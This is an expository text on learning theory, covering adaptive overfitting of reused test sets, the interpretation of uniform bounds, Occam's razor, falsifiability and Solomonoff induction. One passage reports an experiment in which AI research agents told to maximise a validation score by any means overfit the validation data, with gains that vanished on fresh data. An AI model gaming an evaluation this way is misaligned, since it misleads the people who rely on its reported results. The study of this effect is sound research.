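An attack that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described in 2015 shows how much this can matter. Someone submits 400 filters that label messages at random and learns each one's score on a test set of 1,000 messages. They then reverse every filter that scored below 50% and combine all 400 by majority vote. Each vote is right on about 51.3% of the test messages on average, and the majority is right on about 69%. On new mail, the combined filter is right only 50% of the time.

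The union bound explains the difference. For 400 filters fixed in advance, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.07. But which of the 400 filters are reversed depends on their scores, so the final filter could be any of $2^{400}$, and a bound that covers them all has a margin of 0.37. In general, $k$ filters fixed in advance need a test set of order $\ln k$ for a given accuracy, but with $k$ rounds of exact feedback this argument requires a test set of order $k$. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that a test set of order $\sqrt k$ is enough, up to logarithms, if its owner adds random noise to the scores so that each reveals little about individual examples.

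Popular benchmarks have remained much more reliable than the attack might suggest. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues published new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, collected by the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but the ranking of models was largely the same. The newest models did not lose the most accuracy, though we would expect them to if years of reuse had caused the drop, because their developers had the most feedback to learn from. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), the evidence points mainly to differences between the old and new images. Also in 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined over 100 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary reuse.

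Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of reuse by training 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random settings of a model, such as its learning rate, then chose one setting by its score on a validation set and another by its score on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated the reported score on every benchmark, but usually by less than the variation from other sources, such as how the data were split. The two methods often chose the same model. When every model was tuned on the test set, the rankings barely changed, though comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data is still unfair. The finite bound would lead us to expect a small effect, since trying 30 settings instead of one raises the margin on 1,000 test examples only from 0.043 to 0.060.

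Thirty settings are few compared with years of public competition, so the good record of older benchmarks needs a further explanation. One possible explanation comes from Blum and Hardt's *Ladder*, a scoring method that announces a new score only when a model clearly beats the previous best. Most submissions then reveal almost nothing about the test set, and for a fixed accuracy, a test set with size of order $\ln k$ is enough again. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who respond mainly to convincing improvements behave as if they were using the Ladder.

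In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) analyse a version that reveals only whether each model is a new best. Suppose a developer may test 50 models and stops after seven improvements. By then, the developer has learned only which tests brought the improvements. The first test always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 tests in $\binom{49}{6}$, or about 14 million, ways. With 5,000 validation examples, the union bound gives a margin of 0.024 for the first model and 0.047 for the seventh improvement. These margins hold however the developer uses the feedback.

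Their other explanation is that successful models have short descriptions. They let AI research agents improve models using validation scores on eight tasks, then had another agent compress each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A new agent given only this prompt and the training data largely matched the original performance, even at 32 tokens. In one language-modelling task, 16 tokens were enough, but performance fell sharply with eight. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the union bound over all 32-token prompts gives a margin of 0.19. Bertran and colleagues consider this bound loose, because real prompts come from a much smaller set of standard choices. The bound also covers only the reproduced model, not the original.

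To test this explanation, they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. These gains disappeared when a new agent worked from a short prompt, as expected if the gains came from memorised details of the validation set.

Both explanations may fail for benchmarks that report many scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies benchmarks with several criteria, which users can weight as they like. A model that is poor overall can be the best under some weighting, which means that many more submissions count as improvements and reveal something about the test set. With a fixed number of criteria, a test set of order $\ln k$ is still enough for $k$ submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches the order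 of $\ln k$, the test set must be of order $\sqrt k$, as in the general problem of answering adaptive questions.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four benchmarks for language models. They submitted thousands of random "routers", which send each prompt to one of two existing models, and then combined them by majority vote. When they could see only new records in the average score, the final router came first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when they could see the per-task scores of every router that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks. The attack was deliberate, and it is not yet known how often ordinary development leads to the same problem.

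## What does a uniform bound give reason to believe?

Suppose a trained filter has a training error of 2%, and a uniform bound gives a margin of $\epsilon$ at 95% confidence. The 95% is the share of all possible samples on which the margin holds. It is not the probability that this filter's true error is within $\epsilon$ of 2%, because that probability depends only on the samples that give a training error of 2%, and the margin could fail on most of those.

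### Before and after the data

In the discussion under *The State of Tight Bounds*, Krishnapuram attributes this objection to Radford Neal, who had raised it in a conference tutorial. In symbols, the bound

$$\Pr\big[\,|L_D(\hat h) - L_S(\hat h)| > \epsilon\,\big] \leq \delta$$

does not imply

$$\Pr\big[\,|L_D(\hat h) - 0.02| > \epsilon \;\big|\; L_S(\hat h) = 0.02\,\big] \leq \delta.$$

The first probability is an average of conditional probabilities like the second, over all possible training errors. If the average is at most 5%, Markov's inequality implies that the conditional probability is one half or more on at most 10% of samples. A surprisingly good result may come from one of those samples.

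For example, suppose a company buys ready-made filters. Of every 1,000 on the market, 999 are useless, with a true error of 50%, and one has a true error of 30%. The company picks a filter at random and tests it on 100 messages. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.136 at 95% confidence, and the actual probability of a larger gap is only about 0.7%. Now suppose the filter makes 35 mistakes. This result is 54 times as likely from the good filter as from a useless one, but useless filters are 999 times as common, so the probability that the filter is useless is

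$$\frac{999}{999 + 54} \approx 0.95.$$

A useless filter with 35 mistakes has a gap of 0.15, which is outside the margin. So once the company has seen this result, the margin has a 95% chance of being wrong.

The company tested a finished filter on fresh messages, so the example also shows that people can misread test-set bounds in the same way, as Langford pointed out in reply to Krishnapuram. Langford agreed with Neal that this misreading is a fallacy, and answered that people should not read bounds that way. A bound, like a confidence interval, is a procedure that is rarely wrong over repeated draws of the data. In Langford's example, a manager has to judge an employee's work on a learning problem. If the employee reports only that a model gives the data a high probability, the model may have memorised the data. A bound lets the manager check the work with a method that is rarely wrong.

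Langford added that people want a theory that lets them condition on what they have seen without assuming much, and that they can't have one. In the example, the 95% figure depends on how many filters on the market are useless. If only half of them were, the chance that a filter with the same 35 mistakes is useless would be 2%.

Another commenter, Sam, imagined a "VC Insurance Company" to show how the misreading could cost money. Suppose it charges 5 cents for a policy that pays a dollar if a filter's true error exceeds its observed error by more than 0.136. A client who buys a policy for a useless filter before testing it collects only 0.33% of the time, so the company makes money. But if clients can test first, only those whose useless filters made 36 mistakes or fewer buy, and all of them collect. The remedy, given in a later comment, is to sell policies only before the training examples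 exist.

We need a further step to get from the guarantee to a belief about one filter. In a 2025 follow-up to the paper on Occam's razor, Sterkenburg mentions two candidates from classical statistics. Ronald Fisher's argument is that either the margin holds or something exceptional has happened, and that we may reasonably rule out the exception. But in the example both explanations are exceptional, since the company has either found the one good filter in 1,000 or had a very lucky test. Jerzy Neyman's argument is that someone who always acts on such margins will go wrong only a small fraction of the time. This covers a company that applies the margin to every filter it tests, but not one that applies it only to filters that look good.

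### A reason to prefer simple classes

Even with this caution, the guarantee can be a reason to choose one method over another before the data arrive. Sterkenburg uses it in a means-ends argument for a version of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simplicity. If we want a guarantee that ERM will come close to the best rule in a class, the class must have finite VC dimension, and a lower VC dimension gives a stronger guarantee. So we have a reason to express what we already know about a problem in as simple a class as that knowledge allows.

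Suppose a company has 100,000 e-mails and can use blacklists over either 20 chosen words or all 1,000. The VC dimensions are 20 and 1,000, and the union bound gives margins of 0.009 and 0.059 at 95% confidence. The excess error of ERM is then at most 0.019 for the small class and 0.118 for the large one. But if spammers avoid the 20 words, the best rule in the small class might have a true error of 40%, and the guarantee would ensure only that ERM does nearly as well. The company would at least notice the problem, because the training error would probably be close to 40% too.

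Taken to its limit, the advice to prefer simple classes would mean choosing a class with a single rule, which has VC dimension 0 and leaves nothing to learn. Sterkenburg therefore treats prior knowledge as a limit on the preference for simplicity. By the no-free-lunch argument, no class suits every problem, so the justification is always relative to the class.

This kind of simplicity is a property of a class of rules, not of its individual rules. As Judea Pearl pointed out in 1978, an arbitrary set of rules gets the same guarantee as an equally large set of rules with short descriptions. Ebtekar and colleagues give a simple proof that the VC dimension does not favour any particular kind of rule. Reversing every filter's answers on a fixed set of messages, however odd, leaves the VC dimension unchanged, because the filters still produce the same number of distinct labellings on any group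 of messages.

### Simplicity without assuming a simple world

Often nobody knows enough to choose one small class. Sterkenburg's follow-up extends the argument to structural risk minimisation, which uses a sequence of classes and penalises complexity. The learner must fix the sequence in advance. Otherwise it could look at the data, add a class containing only a rule that fits them perfectly, and select that rule without a complexity penalty.

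One objection to this version is that it is circular. The philosopher John Norton argues that appeals to simplicity stand in for particular facts about the subject under study. In 2022 Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues found that structural risk minimisation had a better bound than plain ERM if the truth lay in a simple class, and a worse one if it lay in a complex class. A preference for simplicity might then be justified only if the world is simple.

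Sterkenburg replies that the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. Take 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. Up to a constant factor, the margins with $n$ examples are

$$\sqrt{\frac{100 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}} \quad\text{for ERM on the largest class,}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{j + \ln 100 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}} \quad\text{if class } j \text{ contains the best rule.}$$

At 95% confidence, the second margin is smaller than the first for 95 of the 100 classes. It is 44% smaller for $j = 25$ and only 2% larger for $j = 100$. The learner does not know which class contains the best rule, but a low training error in an early class is a good sign. A high training error, or a rule from one of the last classes, suggests that the sequence was a poor choice and the learner should start again.

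The argument does not assume that the truth is simple, so it avoids the circularity. But it compares upper bounds, and Sterkenburg, discussing Bargagli Stoffi's result, notes that such bounds do not show which method learns faster in a particular case. The argument also doesn't determine which sequence the learner should choose.

### Reliability and falsifiability

The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni had brought learning theory into this debate with *Reliable Reasoning* (2007). They call a method reliable if it has guarantees of this kind. This shifts the problem of induction from whether a conclusion is justified to how often a method succeeds. They are more cautious about simplicity than Sterkenburg. They describe structural risk minimisation as trading fit against "something else", because sine curves look simple but have infinite VC dimension. Sterkenburg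 answers that a class that can fit any data is complex in a natural sense, however few parameters it has.

For structural risk minimisation, Harman and Kulkarni rely on *universal consistency*, which means that the true error tends to the lowest possible value for every distribution. Kevin Kelly and Conor Mayo-Wilson criticised them in 2008 for mentioning only this property. It is weak because even the memorising filter's error tends to zero if the labels are free of noise, since e-mails are finite strings of characters and only countably many are possible.

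Kelly also rejects the wider approach. Kelly thinks Occam's razor should help us find the true theory, and a guarantee about prediction doesn't do that. People also act on their beliefs, and their actions can change the distribution the data came from. Sterkenburg accepts these points as limits on what learning theory covers.

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by observation. A class of rules is similarly open to refutation if some set of labelled examples would contradict every rule in it. On ten messages with different scores, half-lines can produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings. If the labels were coin flips, the probability that some half-line fits all ten would be about 1%, so a perfect fit is evidence of a real pattern. The memorising filters can fit any labels, so a perfect fit by them provides no such evidence.

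Popper defined his own dimension for theories, which David Corfield, Bernhard Schölkopf and Vapnik compared with the VC dimension in 2009. If a class has VC dimension $d$, every set of $d+1$ points has a labelling that refutes the class. Popper's dimension, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain, requires only that some set of $d+1$ points has such a labelling. Three points on a line refute any linear classifier if the middle one has a different label from the other two. Popper's dimension for linear classifiers is therefore 2 for any number of inputs, whereas their VC dimension is 11 when there are ten inputs.

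The difference matters when the learner cannot choose its examples. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) gives a class that is always open to refutation but has infinite VC dimension. Applied to numbered messages, its rules never flag an even-numbered message but can flag any set of odd-numbered ones. A single even-numbered spam message would refute the class, and an experimenter could look for one. But a learner whose sample contains only odd-numbered messages will never see a refutation, and it may have only memorised the sample.

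Other authors doubt that the VC dimension captures Popper's idea. *Falsifiable implies Learnable* (2014) introduces measures that it ties more directly to falsifiability. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) objects that Popper was concerned with the simplicity of a single hypothesis, while the VC dimension describes a class of hypotheses. It adds that the VC dimension does not account for how a learning algorithm arrives at one rule and is not meaningful for neural networks.

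### The case for universal induction

None of these arguments determines which small class to choose. This point is central to the argument in Ebtekar and colleagues' September 2026 paper. A small class prevents overfitting, but the learner may underfit, meaning that even its training error is high. They give the example of functions from the integers 0 to 18 to the same integers. Suppose we observe $f(4) = 4$, $f(8) = 8$ and $f(11) = 11$. About 288 quintillion functions agree with these observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible values of $f(0)$.

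Most people would guess $f(x) = x$, but $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, with arithmetic modulo 19, also fits the data and gives $f(0) = 9$. The first function is a straight line and the second is a cubic of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + ax + b$. Each of these classes has 361 members, so a bound that depends only on class size gives the same guarantee for whichever class we fix before seeing the data.

According to Ebtekar and colleagues, past success alone cannot justify a preference for straight lines, because learning which classes of functions work is itself a learning problem and the same argument applies to it. After any number of past problems, the next function could still be anything. Some preference must therefore come before all experience.

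Their proposal builds on *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It predicts the next symbol of a sequence by averaging the predictions of all possible computer programs, and gives a program of $b$ bits a weight of about $2^{-b}$. Let $\nu$ be the probability that one program gives to a whole sequence, and $\xi$ the probability that the average gives to it. Since $\xi \geq 2^{-b}\nu$,

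$$\log_2\frac{1}{\xi} \;\leq\; \log_2\frac{1}{\nu} + b.$$

Under this logarithmic loss, the average does at most $b$ bits worse than the program over the entire sequence. For a 1,000-bit program and a million-bit sequence, that is at most 0.001 bits per symbol. The inequality holds for every sequence, so the data need not be independent or even random.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so any preference can look like a preference for simplicity in a suitable language. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give the programs access to all the information that the learner already has, including existing programming languages. They prove that, up to a constant, a rival can then do better only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data, and that no short program can be expected to create much of that information. The theorem shows that no realistic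 alternative would be much better, but it does not guarantee accurate predictions.

The most serious objection is that nobody can run this predictor. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points to a fundamental conflict between two requirements for a universal predictor, that it be computable and that it do well on every computable sequence. This conflict goes back to Hilary Putnam's criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Given any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by always choosing the next bit that the predictor considers less likely. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step, although a program that runs the predictor and reverses its choices would get every bit right.

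Solomonoff induction avoids this because it is not computable. The construction applies again to any version that someone can run, and Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the rival that beats such a version takes only about as long to compute. They present their predictor as an ideal for unlimited computing power, and say the evidence that modern AI systems approximate it is preliminary.

The theorem is also limited to the logarithmic loss, which lets an uncertain predictor hedge. This limit is especially important when comparing the theorem with uniform bounds. If each prediction is either right or wrong, a sequence built by Putnam's method makes even the ideal predictor wrong every time, while at least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. The theorem therefore fails for the loss that counts a spam filter's mistakes.

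### What each kind of evidence assumes

| Evidence | Fixed before seeing the data | Assumption about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Test-set bound | One finished rule | Independent test examples from the distribution where the rule will be used |
| Uniform bound | The class, or the sequence of classes | The same, for the training examples |
| Interval from cross-validation | The learning algorithm | The same, and usually that the algorithm is stable |
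| Probability given the observed error | Prior probabilities | The probability model is right |
| Universal induction | The reference computer and background information | None, but the guarantee is only relative to other predictors |

The first three kinds of evidence need independent examples from an unchanging distribution, and Langford considers this a serious limit on all such bounds. Krishnapuram gives the example of a prostate cancer test whose developers check it only on men in the United States, so the result may not apply to other patients. Suppose the test is wrong for 5% of American patients and 20% of others, and half of its future patients are American. Its true error will be 12.5%, but the estimate from American patients will settle at 5%, and a larger sample of them will make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

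Taking several samples from one patient breaks independence in a different way. If 1,000 samples come from 100 patients, ten from each, and the test is either right on all of a patient's samples or wrong on all of them, the data amount to only 100 independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 0.136, instead of the 0.043 it would give for 1,000 independent examples.

Langford mentions bounds that rely on a weaker assumption, that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering of the examples is equally likely. The shuffling step in the 1971 proof needs only exchangeability, because it compares two halves of one randomly split pool. But exchangeability still fails if the new examples differ systematically from the old ones.
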